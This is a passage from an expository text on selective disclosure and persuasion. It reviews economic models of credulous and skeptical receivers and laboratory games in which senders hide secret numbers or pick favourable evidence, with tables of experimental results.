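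Whether suspicion is justified also depends on what the sender could gain by hiding something. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a receiver takes action 0 if she thinks the probability of a good state is below 1/3, action 3 if it is above 2/3, and action 2 in between. The sender's payoff equals the number of the action. Suppose a public experiment leaves her believing the probability is 3/4. She takes action 3, which is the sender's best outcome, so he has no reason to run hidden experiments and conceal the results, and she can safely keep her naive belief.

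Suppose the public experiment leaves her probability of the good state at 1/2, so she would take action 2. A sender who can privately run a conclusive test would gain by running it and showing the result only if it is good. If a share *p* of senders can do this, the probability of the good state after silence is (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*). When *p* exceeds 1/2, this falls below 1/3 and she should take action 0. The warning "he may have run other tests" could therefore change her action from 2 to 0 when her probability is 1/2, but it should make no difference when it is 3/4.

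### How senders respond

A warning that many receivers hear also changes what it pays senders to hide. Suppose quality is uniform between 0 and 1, every sender can prove his quality for free, and he earns the average of the receivers' guesses. A share *n* of receivers are credulous and guess 0.5 after silence. The rest know that senders hide everything below some threshold *t*, so they guess *t*/2, the true average among silent senders. A sender exactly at the threshold earns the same either way:

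*t* = *n* × 0.5 + (1 − *n*) × *t*/2

which gives *t* = *n*/(1 + *n*).

| Credulous receivers (*n*) | Senders who stay silent (*t*) | Average quality of silent senders | Credulous receiver's error after silence | Her average error over all senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.111 |
| 25% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.041 |
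| 0% | 0% | – | – | 0 |

Suppose a warning cuts the credulous share from 50% to 25%. A sender who stays silent then earns 0.20 on average, down from 0.33. A sender with quality 0.25 used to hide it and now shows it. One with quality 0.1 still hides it but earns less.

The receivers who ignored the warning benefit too, because a fifth of senders now stay silent instead of a third. These receivers' average error over all senders falls from 0.111 to 0.080. When a sender is silent, though, they overestimate quality by 0.40 instead of 0.33, because the senders who started disclosing were the best of those who had been hiding. A researcher who looked only at how these receivers react to silence would conclude that the warning had made them less accurate. Over all receivers and all senders, the average overestimate falls from 0.056 to 0.020. It would have fallen only to 0.028 if senders had not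 changed what they disclosed.

A warning can also change the average quality of silent senders, which is what receivers are trying to guess. Before the warning, that average was 0.17. If a regulator publishes this figure and half of the credulous receivers adopt it as their guess, the threshold settles at 0.22 and the average falls to 0.11. The newly warned receivers are much closer than when they guessed 0.5, but their guess is still too high. A warning that explains the senders' motive would stay accurate for longer.

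Cursed equilibrium gives the same threshold with χ in place of *n*. Eyster and Rabin derive it for a politician who can reveal or conceal how recently she did something unseemly. She wants a low estimate, so their cutoff is one minus this threshold, or 1/(1 + χ). A market where half the receivers are fully credulous therefore has the same threshold and average guess as one where every receiver is half cursed. A researcher needs the individual guesses to tell the two markets apart, since these would be 0.50 and 0.17 in the mixed market but 0.33 for everyone in the other.

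### Overcorrection

A strong warning was harmless in that example because every sender had proof, so assuming the worst about silence was correct once no receiver was credulous. In Dye's model with half the senders lacking proof, receivers who assume the worst are off by 0.41, while neutral receivers are off by only 0.09. Suppose all receivers start out neutral, and a warning leads some of them to the correct estimate and others to assume the worst. If senders don't change what they hide, the average error falls only if the warning corrects nearly four receivers for each one it leads to assume the worst. If harm grows with the square of the error, the warning has to correct more than twenty-two for each one to reduce the average harm.

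The worst-case inference is even less accurate once senders respond to it. If every receiver assumed the worst, every sender with proof would show it, even if his quality was very low. The only silent senders would be those with no proof. Receivers would value them all at zero, although their average quality is 0.5, so the estimates would be too low by 0.5 on average. Receivers would benefit from seeing more proof, since 50% of senders would show it, compared with 29% in equilibrium, but senders with no proof would be worse off.

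Credulity does much less damage in this market. If every receiver drew a neutral inference from silence, senders with proof would hide anything below 0.5, and silent senders would have an average quality of 0.417. If no receivers were credulous, that average would be 0.414. A warning that stated the correct estimate would therefore stay accurate however many people believed it, unlike the regulator's figure in the market where every sender has proof.

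### What vigilance costs with honest speakers

Epistemic vigilance is cognitive scientists' term for the tendency to weigh a speaker's motives before believing what they say. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian model of listeners who hear only true statements from speakers who may have an agenda. In its example, an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not.

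Credulous listeners in the model, who assume that the speaker wants to inform them, learn quickly from cooperative speakers but are easy to mislead. Vigilant listeners, who allow for bias, learn more slowly but infer the truth more accurately, even from speakers who only want to persuade. They do this by considering what else the speaker could have said. For example, an investigator who could truthfully say that most patients improved would be unlikely to say only that some did.

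These results come from simulated listeners, so they show what vigilance could achieve rather than what people do. The vigilant listener also needs a reasonable idea of how common persuaders are. Suppose a drug is equally likely to be good or poor. With a good drug, 60% of patients improve; with a poor one, 20% do. Each of ten speakers describes one patient. An honest speaker picks a patient at random, while a persuader always picks one who improved.

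Suppose the drug is good and all ten speakers are honest, and they describe six patients who improved and four who didn't. A credulous listener ends up 98% sure that the drug is good. A vigilant listener who thinks each speaker is 50% likely to be a persuader expects 80% of reports to be favorable if the drug is good and 60% if it is poor. She hears 60%, so her belief that the drug is good falls from 50% to 26%. She discounts each favorable report because a persuader might have made it, but gives each unfavorable one full weight because only an honest speaker would make it. More honest reports in the same proportion would make her more certain of the wrong answer.

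Her suspicion leads to the opposite error if all ten speakers are persuaders. She hears ten favorable reports even if the drug is poor, and becomes 95% sure that it is good. These persuaders say the same thing whatever the truth is, unlike the investigator choosing between "some" and "most", so she can learn nothing about the drug from them. To do better, she would have to revise her opinion of the speakers as well as of the drug.

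### Distrust and rival explanations

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, describe a receiver who does revise her trust. Someone tells her how a signal came about, and she gives this account a weight of τ and some alternative account the remaining 1 − τ. Her likelihood for a signal *s* is then

τ × P(*s* | state, stated account) + (1 − τ) × P(*s* | state, alternative account)

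and she applies Bayes' rule as usual. Noor and Yang show that this is equivalent to first updating her trust in the two accounts and then averaging the conclusions she would draw from each. If the signal was very unlikely on the stated account, her trust in that account falls. Their example is an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, which is so improbable that the reader suspects a scam.

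Suppose a seller claims to show randomly chosen reviews. As before, 70% of reviews are favorable if the product is good and 30% if it is bad, and the buyer starts at 50%. She is 90% sure that the seller is telling the truth. If he isn't, she assumes he picked favorable reviews from a pool so large that he could always find enough. One favorable review raises her estimate that the product is good to 66%, and three raise it to 77%. But ten out of ten raise it to only 56%. A random sample would rarely look that good even for a good product, so her trust in the seller drops from 90% to 11%. A buyer who trusted him completely would be almost certain that the product was good.

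In this model a warning can lower τ, but what the receiver then concludes depends on what she thinks an untrustworthy source does. If she thinks it produces noise, she discounts the good news she sees and moves back toward her prior, but she infers nothing bad from what is missing. She makes that inference only if she thinks an untrustworthy source hides bad news. "Don't believe everything you read" may therefore have a different effect from "sellers leave out bad reviews", even on a receiver who accepts both.

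Noor and Yang also note that people who distrust a source can look as if they are breaking Bayes' rule when they are applying it to a different account of the evidence. They cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they were not fully confident in the account they were given. An experimenter who tells receivers exactly how a sender picks evidence therefore can't assume that they fully believe the description.

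Even a demanding receiver can go wrong if she considers only the evidence in front of her. In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) study a sender who chooses which variables to disclose and proposes a causal story about them. The receiver sees the true statistical relationships among the disclosed variables. A credulous receiver accepts any story that fits those relationships, so if two variables are correlated, the sender can always persuade her that one causes the other. A skeptical receiver accepts a story only if the data rule out every rival story, so the sender cannot convince her that a causal link runs opposite to its true direction.

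He can still convince her of a causal link that doesn't exist. In one of their examples, people with MBAs earn more only because ability and social skills lead both to the degree and to higher pay. Job experience also raises pay. A business school discloses data on degrees, pay and experience. Degrees and experience are unrelated overall, but related among people with the same pay. If those three variables are the only ones involved, this pattern fits just one causal story, in which degrees and experience both raise pay. A skeptical employee therefore concludes that an MBA would increase her earnings. She has ruled out every other explanation that uses the disclosed variables, but hasn't considered which variables the school left out.

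Her employer, who would have to pay for the degree, couldn't correct her by disclosing only the data on ability. Among people of equal ability, those with MBAs would still earn more because of their social skills, and she would still believe that the degree was the reason. The school needed only one well-chosen variable to mislead her, but to correct her he would have to disclose every common cause of degrees and pay.

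## Laboratory games in which senders conceal a fact

In the models above, the share of credulous receivers is an assumption. Economists have tried to measure it by paying students to play the disclosure game. Theory predicts unraveling in these experiments, but senders hide many of their numbers. Receivers usually guess that a hidden number is below average, yet they still guess too high.

### The basic game

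Several later experiments build on the game that Jin and colleagues ran with 324 participants at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, the computer paired each sender with a receiver at random and drew a secret number from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The sender saw the number and chose whether to report it. The receiver saw either the number or a blank space, and guessed the number to the nearest half. If the number was *b* and the guess was *a*, the players earned

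receiver: 110 − 20 × |*b* − *a*|^1.4

sender: 110 − 20 × |5 − *a*|^1.4

A receiver earned 110 units for an exact guess and 90 for a guess that was off by one. Whatever the true number was, a sender earned 110 if the receiver guessed 5 and 57 if she guessed 3, and lost 29 if she guessed 1. Everyone saw these payoffs in a table and was told in the instructions that senders earn more from higher guesses. At 200 units to the dollar, being off by one cost a receiver about ten cents.

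One group of participants kept the same role throughout and never learned how a round had turned out. A second group also got no feedback, but the computer reassigned roles each round. A third group switched roles and saw the secret number, the guess and their own earnings after every round. The table gives the results from the 2018 draft by Jin and colleagues; the published appendix repeats the middle column.

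| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 120 | 90 |
| Disclosure rate for a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Disclosure rate for a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Disclosure rate for a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Disclosure rate for a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Disclosure rate for a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
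| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Overestimate | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

A receiver who treated a blank as uninformative would infer 3. Without feedback, receivers moved about 60% of the way from 3 to the true average, which corresponds to a χ of 0.40 in Eyster and Rabin's model of partial credulity.

Assuming the worst, that silence always hid a 1, would also have been wrong, but it would have lowered a receiver's earnings only slightly. In the group with fixed roles, senders stayed silent 884 times. They were hiding a 1 in 49% of cases, a 2 in 35%, a 3 in 11%, and a 4 or a 5 in the remaining 5%. With this mix, always guessing 1.5 would have earned a receiver about 95 units per silent round, and always guessing 2 almost as much. Always guessing 1 would have earned 92, and always guessing 3 only 75.

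Jin and colleagues found the same overestimate when they repeated the version with changing roles and no feedback on 212 people at New York University. Receivers guessed 2.08 on average, while the true average was 1.63. When the secret numbers ran from 1 to 10, another 84 participants at Harvard guessed 3.42 on average, while the true average was 2.62.

Some of the overestimate may not come from silence. When senders in the fixed-role group disclosed a 1, receivers still guessed 1.25 on average, although there was nothing left to infer. Careless errors can only raise a guess of 1, and some receivers may have guessed high because they felt sorry for the sender. But generosity seems unlikely to explain the guesses after silence. In New York, 26 participants guessed an earlier hidden number again when their guess no longer affected any sender's pay. If they had been generous before, their guesses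 should have fallen, but they rose by 0.21, a change that was not statistically significant. Risk aversion also explains little of the overestimate. According to the published appendix, a moderately risk-averse receiver should have guessed 1.67 instead of 1.62.

Higher stakes did not help receivers much. After the main rounds, the fixed-role participants played once more for ten times the money, against a computer that copied an earlier opponent's choice. Receivers' guesses were about 0.7 away from the most profitable guess, compared with 0.8 before, but senders made smaller mistakes when the stakes rose.

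Jin and colleagues also asked receivers what percentage of senders had disclosed each number. Receivers knew that hardly anyone disclosed a 1. But those in the fixed-role group thought 27% of senders with a 2 had disclosed it, when 42% had, and they also underestimated disclosure of 3s. They therefore overestimated the chance that a sender who left a blank had a 2 or a 3.

Senders understood receivers better. In the fixed-role group, they believed that the average guess after silence was 2.27, which was almost exactly right, and in all three groups more than 85% of their choices were consistent with their beliefs. Without feedback, most senders with a 2 hid it, which was the more profitable choice according to calculations in the 2018 draft.

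### What feedback changed

Feedback nearly eliminated the overestimate, but it took dozens of rounds. In the first 15 rounds with feedback, receivers guessed an average of 2.19 after silence, when the true average was 1.90. In the last 15, they guessed 1.50 and the true average was 1.46. The true average fell because senders were learning too, and by the last five rounds they disclosed two thirds of their 2s and every 3. Receivers who learned they had guessed too high lowered their next guess, but those who had guessed too low did not reliably raise theirs.

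Repetition alone did much less. In the fixed-role group without feedback, the overestimate was 0.51 in the first 15 rounds and 0.59 in the last 15. Guesses fell slightly, but the true average fell faster as senders disclosed more over time. Experience hiding numbers didn't help much either, since participants who switched roles guessed about the same after silence as those who never switched. According to the 2018 draft, many participants looked sophisticated as senders but naive as receivers.

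It is less clear what the receivers with feedback had learned. Asked at the end what share of 2s senders had disclosed, they said 32%, when the true figure was 50%. In an earlier draft, Jin, Luca and Martin concluded that feedback produces equilibrium behavior without reducing strategic naivety. The receivers may have learned only that high guesses after a blank lose money. If so, there is little reason to expect the lesson to carry over to a new kind of sender. The 32% figure isn't strong evidence of this, though, because Jin and colleagues asked about all 45 rounds at once and paid nothing for accurate answers.

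After round 45, participants in the two groups with changing roles saw how many times senders in their session had reported and not reported each number. This was enough to work out the average hidden number exactly. They then played five more rounds. In the group without feedback, the average guess after silence was 2.13 in the five rounds before they saw the figures and 2.17 in the five after, while the true average was about 1.6. In the group with feedback, the average guess rose from 1.43 to 1.61. Neither change was significant.

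The VoxEU column and the 2015 draft by Jin, Luca and Martin both reported that such figures improved guesses, but the 2018 draft reverses that conclusion. The 2018 test could have missed a modest benefit, because it was small and had no comparison group that kept playing without the figures. The group without feedback had about 100 silent rounds before and after the figures were shown, and the group with feedback had under 60. Still, guesses in the no-feedback group remained half a point too high even though players had more or less been shown the answer, and the column's result now looks like weak support for publishing disclosure rates.

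### Familiar settings, conversation and a second number

Montero and Sheth, in *Naivety about hidden information*, tested whether receivers reason better about a real business than about a secret number. They recruited 303 participants at the University of Nottingham. Each sender faced two receivers, roles stayed fixed for 30 rounds, and nobody got feedback. One group played with plain numbers. Another played as restaurant owners and customers, with a card modeled on the hygiene ratings that British restaurants display. A third group also used plain numbers, but the two receivers could chat for up to a minute before guessing separately.

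Neither change made receivers significantly more skeptical. Senders expected the restaurant setting to matter. They thought customers would guess 1.89 after silence, while receivers of plain numbers would guess 2.29. Customers actually guessed 2.19, close to the plain-number group's 2.26.

In their chats, receivers seldom discussed the key question of why a sender might hide a number. Of 2,302 messages, 611 were about what to enter and only 70 suggested a reason for hiding a number. Pairs that had sent more messages suggesting a reason guessed somewhat lower, but this result was only marginally significant. It also doesn't show that the messages helped, since receivers who already understood the game would have been more likely to write them.

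Montero and Sheth's data contain less noise than Jin and colleagues'. In the plain-number group, receivers guessed on average 1.04 when the sender disclosed a 1 and exactly 2 when the sender disclosed a 2, but they still guessed 0.30 too high after silence. Senders also made mistakes, as those with middling numbers would have earned more by disclosing more often. A market can therefore fail to unravel even when receivers are fairly skeptical. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015), whom Montero and Sheth cite, found that workers revealed their productivity too rarely in a game where a computer played the receiver, so credulous receivers could not have been the cause.

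Silence might be easier to interpret next to something the same sender chose to show. If a company reports its sales in New York but not in Boston, for example, readers may compare the two and wonder why it omitted Boston. In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) gave senders either one secret number or two independent ones, and let those with two show both, one or neither. 120 Maryland undergraduates, half in each version, played 50 rounds in fixed roles without feedback. Receivers guessed each number separately.

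Senders with two numbers disclosed more of the low ones, and the disclosure rate for 2s rose from 29% to 51%. In 37% of rounds these senders showed one number and hid the other, and in 87% of those cases the hidden number was no higher than the visible one. Senders expected receivers to notice this pattern. They predicted that receivers would guess 1.75 on average for a number hidden beside a visible one, and 1.97 when both numbers were hidden.

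Receivers' average guess for a hidden number was higher in the version with two numbers (2.58) than in the version with one (2.25), the opposite of what senders feared. It stayed higher when one of the two numbers was visible. Farina and Leccese also paid receivers to state how likely they thought each possible value of a hidden number was, and found no significant increase in skepticism. Perhaps receivers gave less attention to each number when they had two to guess, but the higher guesses are still surprising.

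| Version | True average after silence | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham, plain numbers | 1.96 | 2.26 | 0.30 |
| Nottingham, receivers can chat | 1.96 | 2.23 | 0.27 |
| Nottingham, restaurant ratings | 1.82 | 2.19 | 0.37 |
| Maryland, one number | 1.79 | 2.25 | 0.46 |
| Maryland, two numbers | 1.87 | 2.58 | 0.71 |

The senders in Maryland disclosed more bad news because they expected a reaction that did not occur. Similarly, companies might disclose more after a public warning if they believe it has made customers suspicious, even if it hasn't.

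### When the skeptical conclusion is unwelcome

Buyers, patients and voters often care what the truth turns out to be, unlike players guessing a secret number, and this may affect how they interpret an omission. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) gave receivers an intelligence test, then had senders message some of them about how they had ranked. Each message listed one or more ranks and had to include the true one, so senders could be vague but could not lie. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the true rank.

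Some senders earned more if the receiver guessed a good rank. When such a sender says "second, third or fourth", a skeptical receiver infers fourth, because the sender would have been more precise about a better rank. Other senders earned more if the receiver guessed a poor rank, so a skeptical receiver infers second from the same message. Skepticism therefore required some receivers to think worse of their own intelligence and others to think better of it. Hagenbach and Saucet compared both groups with receivers who guessed a rank that had no personal meaning. Each participant played ten games without feedback, for 2,000 games in total.

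Receivers were significantly less skeptical when skepticism meant concluding that they had done badly than when the rank meant nothing to them. When it meant concluding that they had done well, they were about as skeptical as with a meaningless rank, so they clearly could draw skeptical conclusions about their own intelligence. The effect grew with the threat to their self-image, since skeptical guesses were rarer when they implied a very low rank than when they implied a slightly disappointing one.

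Receivers' prior beliefs about themselves also mattered. Those who had expected to do well in the test were more skeptical of senders who disparaged them and less skeptical of senders who flattered them. Some of this could be ordinary Bayesian reasoning, because a person with good reason to think she did well should give more weight to the better ranks in a vague message. The comparison with neutral ranks has a related weakness, since receivers had no personal history to draw on for those ranks. But differences in prior beliefs would not easily explain why unflattering conclusions lowered skepticism below the neutral level while flattering ones did not raise it above that level. Hagenbach and Saucet suggest that receivers of neutral ranks may already have been as skeptical as they could be.

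### Why receivers guess too high

Wishful thinking can't explain the overestimates in the games with secret numbers, because receivers had no reason to hope for any particular number. The remaining explanations are that receivers had wrong beliefs about what senders do and that they had trouble working out what to infer from silence.

Montero and Sheth's data allow a rough split between the two. Every five rounds, they paid receivers for accurate estimates of how often senders disclosed each number, then used Bayes' rule to calculate the average hidden number those estimates implied. Across all three groups, the true average was 1.92, the estimates implied 2.15, and receivers guessed 2.22. Wrong beliefs about senders therefore account for about three quarters of the overestimate. Risk aversion or sympathy for senders could explain some of the remaining gap between what receivers guessed and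 what their own beliefs implied.

Other results don't fit the explanation that receivers reason well from bad information. After round 45, Jin and colleagues showed participants figures that corrected any wrong beliefs about disclosure rates, but guesses didn't change. People who had just been hiding 2s themselves also had good information about what senders do. A receiver may know why she would hide a 2 and still not consider, when she sees a blank, which numbers the sender would have shown. Doing so requires what psychologists and economists call hypothetical or contingent thinking, which means thinking through situations that may not have occurred. The beliefs that receivers state may be unreliable for the same reason, because a receiver who has never thought about what a sender with a 3 would do has to make up an answer when an experimenter asks.

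Limited depth of reasoning is a more specific version of this idea, in which receivers may stop partway through the unraveling argument. The first step lowers a receiver's guess from 3 to 1.5 or 2, depending on whether she thinks a sender with a 3 would show it, and one or two more steps lower it to 1. The average guess of 2.24 in Jin and colleagues' fixed-role group would fit half the receivers guessing 3 and half guessing 1.5, but it would fit just as well if all receivers lowered their guesses partway by the same amount.

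Receivers could do well without following the whole chain of reasoning. The most profitable guess against the senders they faced was 1.5, which takes one step to reach. If depth of reasoning is the problem, many receivers must be failing at the first step, which is to recognize that the sender chose to stay silent.

Some evidence suggests that people who reason better are more skeptical of silence. Montero and Sheth gave participants three puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and guesses after silence were 0.08 lower for each additional correct answer. In Hagenbach and Saucet's experiment, receivers who did better on the intelligence test were also more skeptical, consistent with the link Schipper and Li (2020) found between intelligence and levels of reasoning in such games. Hagenbach and Saucet estimate that receivers took fewer steps toward the skeptical guess when that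 guess threatened their self-image, so motivation may reduce skepticism partly by making people stop thinking sooner.

The explanations are compatible, and how much each matters probably differs between people. In the neutral games, the evidence favors difficulty with hypothetical thinking as the main cause and wrong beliefs about senders as largely a symptom of it. The argument's weakest point is its heavy reliance on the small test with disclosure figures. Farina and Leccese designed the second number to aid hypothetical thinking, but it did not help receivers, which counts somewhat against any simple remedy.

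### What the instructions give away

Receivers in these games had far more help than most people get. Jin and colleagues told participants that the sender always knew the number, could only report it or stay silent, and earned more when the receiver guessed high. A blank space therefore meant that the sender had chosen to withhold the number. From the earlier list of warnings, every receiver had been told the motive and the fact of withholding, but they did not know how often senders hid each number.

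So people can overestimate hidden numbers by 0.3 to 0.5 on a five-point scale even after both of these warnings. But none of the experiments included a group that played without the information, so they can't show how much it helped. Without it, receivers might have guessed close to 3, in which case most of the correction came from the instructions, or they might have guessed much the same. The games also provide almost no evidence about whether people notice omissions, because a blank appeared where receivers were looking for a number, up to 45 times in a session.

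Studies of the argument from silence come closer to everyday conditions. Readers of the stories about the politician's ignored question and the maths teacher's reference treated a failure to say something as an admission, although nobody had warned them or explained a game to them. But the politician and the applicant were fictional, so there was no true answer to show whether readers had inferred too much or too little.

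The public also seems suspicious of missing hygiene ratings. Montero and Sheth cite a 2019 survey for Britain's Food Standards Agency, in which 62% of respondents associated a business that displays no rating with poor hygiene. Another 17% thought that inspectors might not have visited, and 9% that the owner hadn't got round to putting the sticker up. The survey question drew attention to the missing sticker, so fewer people may think about it when they go out to eat.

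Those respondents' innocent explanations can't be true in the games described here, because every sender has a number and silence is always deliberate. In other experiments, the sender may be uninformed. Hagenbach and Saucet cite King and Wallin (1991) and Dickhaut and colleagues (2003), who found that unraveling fails more often when the sender is less likely to be informed, as Dye's theory predicts.

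## Laboratory games in which senders pick the best evidence

In the games with secret numbers, receivers could tell from a blank that something was missing. When senders select from a larger pool, receivers may have to rely only on what they know about the pool. Farina and colleagues used the red and yellow urns described earlier to test how well people apply that knowledge. A balls are the best evidence that the urn is red, and D balls the best evidence that it is yellow.

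The researchers recruited 414 students at Columbia and New York University and assigned each to one of six versions of the game. The versions differed in how many balls the sender could show (up to one or up to three) and how many he drew (exactly that number, ten, or fifty). Participants kept the same role for 30 rounds and were randomly paired in each round. After seeing the balls the sender chose to show, the receiver stated the probability that the urn was red. The sender earned more when the receiver stated a higher probability, while the receiver had the best chance of winning a prize if she reported what she believed.

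Both players knew how many balls the sender had drawn and how many he could show, so wrong beliefs about the size of the pool can't explain the receivers' mistakes. After every round, both saw the color of the urn and every ball the sender had drawn. The results below come from the last 15 rounds, by which time each receiver had seen at least 15 senders' full sets of balls.

### What senders showed

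When senders had drawn only as many balls as they could show, they left more than a third of the spaces blank. In theory, they could hide a D, since a skeptical receiver treats a blank as a D anyway, but they hid more than just Ds. When they had drawn ten or fifty balls, they filled between 95% and 100% of the spaces.

Senders mostly chose their best balls. In the last 15 rounds, 56% of senders made the choice that theory predicted at least 80% of the time, and 24% made it every time.

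A minority of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed their worst when it was yellow, even when they had plenty of As. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception averse. In the version with three spaces and fifty balls, they made up 17% of senders and averaged 51 points a round, against 65 for senders who played roughly as theory predicts. With three spaces and ten balls, they made up 9% and averaged 32 points, against 60 for the other group.

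Senders who refuse to show As from yellow urns make selected evidence more trustworthy. If every sender showed an A whenever they had one, an A picked from fifty balls would be almost no evidence of a red urn. It is still modest evidence if some senders with yellow urns refuse to show theirs.

### How far receivers adjusted

When the sender had drawn one ball and it was an A, receivers put the probability of a red urn at 0.82 on average, exactly what the contents of the urns imply. When the sender had picked the A from fifty balls, they put it at 0.64. Receivers understood that the picked A was weaker evidence, but they still gave it too much weight. Given how senders actually behaved, the paper's regressions imply that the best answer was about 0.55.

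Farina and colleagues extended this comparison to all messages by averaging the grades in each one, counting an A as 4, a B as 3, a C as 2, and a D or a blank as 1. Among messages with the same average, they compared how much receivers lowered their guesses when the pool was larger with how much they should have lowered them.

| Spaces | Change in pool | Fall in receivers' guesses (points out of 100) | Fall in the best guess |
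|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From 1 to 10 | 19 | 29 |
| 1 | From 1 to 50 | 17 | 26 |
| 3 | From 3 to 10 | 25 | 31 |
| 3 | From 3 to 50 | 28 | 43 |

Receivers made about two thirds of the necessary adjustment in three of these comparisons and four fifths in the other. They also gave too little credit to senders who had less freedom to choose. Showing three As from a pool of ten balls is much stronger evidence than showing one. For messages with the same average grade and a pool of ten, the best guess was 18 points higher when the sender had space for three balls instead of one, but receivers guessed only 8 points higher.

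So receivers who know the size of the pool adjust in the right direction, but not far enough. It is harder to say how much of the adjustment came from being told the size, because the experiment had no group that wasn't told. Receivers also saw every sender's unused balls after each round, so they could have learned the pool size from experience.

A sizable error remained despite so much feedback, whereas feedback nearly eliminated the overestimate in Jin and colleagues' game. One likely reason is that receivers in that game learned the exact secret number and could see how far off they had been. A receiver who says 0.64 and then learns that the urn was yellow can't tell whether 0.64 was a bad guess or she was unlucky. To tell, she would need to remember many rounds and count how often an A came from a yellow urn.

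### Errors after blanks and after selected balls

To compare mistakes across the six versions, Farina and colleagues calculated a response gap, which is the receiver's guess minus the best guess given what senders in that version actually did. For example, a receiver who guessed 60% when the evidence justified 50% has a gap of 10.

| Spaces | Balls drawn | Gap after all messages | Gap when every space was full | Gap when every space was blank |
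|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 11.7 | 11.6 | – |
| 1 | 50 | 10.0 | 10.1 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 5.2 | −3.3 | 14.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.3 | 4.7 | – |
| 3 | 50 | 12.1 | 11.3 | – |

Receivers overestimated by 10 to 15 points after seeing nothing, and by 5 to 12 points after seeing a full set of balls from a larger pool. The two kinds of error differed significantly in only one comparison, between 14.6 points after three blanks and 4.7 points after three balls chosen from ten. But the 14.6 figure comes from only 39 messages. Most messages in the version with three spaces and three balls were partly blank, and the averages imply that receivers overestimated by about 8 points after those.

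Farina and colleagues add a mix of credulous and sophisticated receivers to their model, and this mix could produce both errors. In *Selective disclosure*, an earlier study now merged into theirs, Ispano called the credulous receiver's mistake an "all you see is what there is" bias.

Rough arithmetic shows that this fits the data well. If a third of receivers are credulous and guess 0.82 after seeing an A picked from fifty balls, while the others guess 0.55, the average is 0.64, as observed. If a sender drew one ball and left the space blank, the credulous third would guess 0.50. The correct answer is 0.18 if senders hide only Ds, and 0.30 if they hide Cs as well. If the other receivers answer correctly, the average guess should therefore be 7 to 11 points too high. The measured gap was 9.9 points.

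The mix of types doesn't fit the data perfectly. A credulous receiver, who takes evidence at face value, should make no mistake when the sender drew only one ball, yet guesses in that case were still 5 points too high. Gaps were also larger after messages with poor grades. The mix of types predicts this, because a credulous receiver's worst errors come after a mediocre ball picked from a large pool, but a general reluctance to move far from 50% would predict it too.

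### Whether selection does more harm

Farina and colleagues conclude that selection distorts receivers' beliefs more than concealment does, because selection is far more common. Nearly every message was selected in the versions where senders had a larger pool of evidence to choose from, while receivers encountered concealment only about a third of the time in the versions without a larger pool.

With one space, the average gap rose from 6.6 points to between 10 and 12 when the pool grew. With three spaces, the gap hardly changed when the pool grew from three balls to ten, but more than doubled with fifty. Simple averages understate the effect because receivers overestimate poor-looking messages most, and larger pools make those messages rarer. Among messages with the same grade, the gap increased by 6 to 15 points in all four comparisons.

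Another measure of the damage is how much of the available information receivers used. The next table gives the correlation between the urn's color and three sets of guesses. The predictions differ slightly from the earlier ones because they are calculated from the balls that senders actually drew.

| Spaces | Balls drawn | Predicted by theory | Best possible guesses | Actual guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
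| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

With fifty balls, senders revealed far more information than theory predicts, largely because of the deception-averse minority. When senders had three spaces, receivers failed to use most of this extra information. When senders had one space, receivers' mistakes lost about as much information in the small pool (0.15) as in the larger ones (0.17 and 0.15). Selection therefore looks more harmful on this measure only with three spaces. The two measures can disagree because the correlation would stay the same if receivers guessed ten points too high after every message.

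The conclusion also depends on how much room senders have to show evidence. A blank misled these receivers about as much as a handpicked ball did, so concealment could do more harm when senders have few items and plenty of room to show them.

### Selected evidence compared with random evidence

A larger pool makes the sender's choice more powerful, but every sender in these games chose strategically. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) compared strategic choice with effectively random choice. In its Montreal experiment, a project consisted of two bins, each equally likely to hold 50 red balls or 50 blue ones, and every red ball was worth one point. A persuader picked one bin to reveal, and an evaluator then either took the value of the project or kept a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. The persuader earned 100 points if the evaluator took the project and nothing otherwise.

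For the first 30 rounds, the persuader picked a bin to reveal without knowing the color of either. A red bin then meant that the project was worth 75 points on average, and a blue one 25. For the next 30, the computer privately showed him the color of one bin before he picked, and the evaluator knew this from the instructions. His best strategy was to reveal that bin if it was red and the other one if it was blue. If he did this, a red bin meant an average value of only 67. A blue bin meant that both were blue and the project was worth nothing, because he would reveal the other bin only if the one he had seen was blue.

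An evaluator who understood this would stop taking the project after a red bin when she has 70 points to keep, and after a blue bin when she has 10. In both situations, theory predicts that the rate of taking the project falls from 100% to 0%.

| Persuader | Bin shown and sum she could keep | Took the project, blind choice | Took the project, informed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Red, 70 | 51% | 46% |
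| Human | Blue, 10 | 60% | 43% |
| Computer | Red, 70 | 65% | 46% |
| Computer | Blue, 10 | 88% | 37% |

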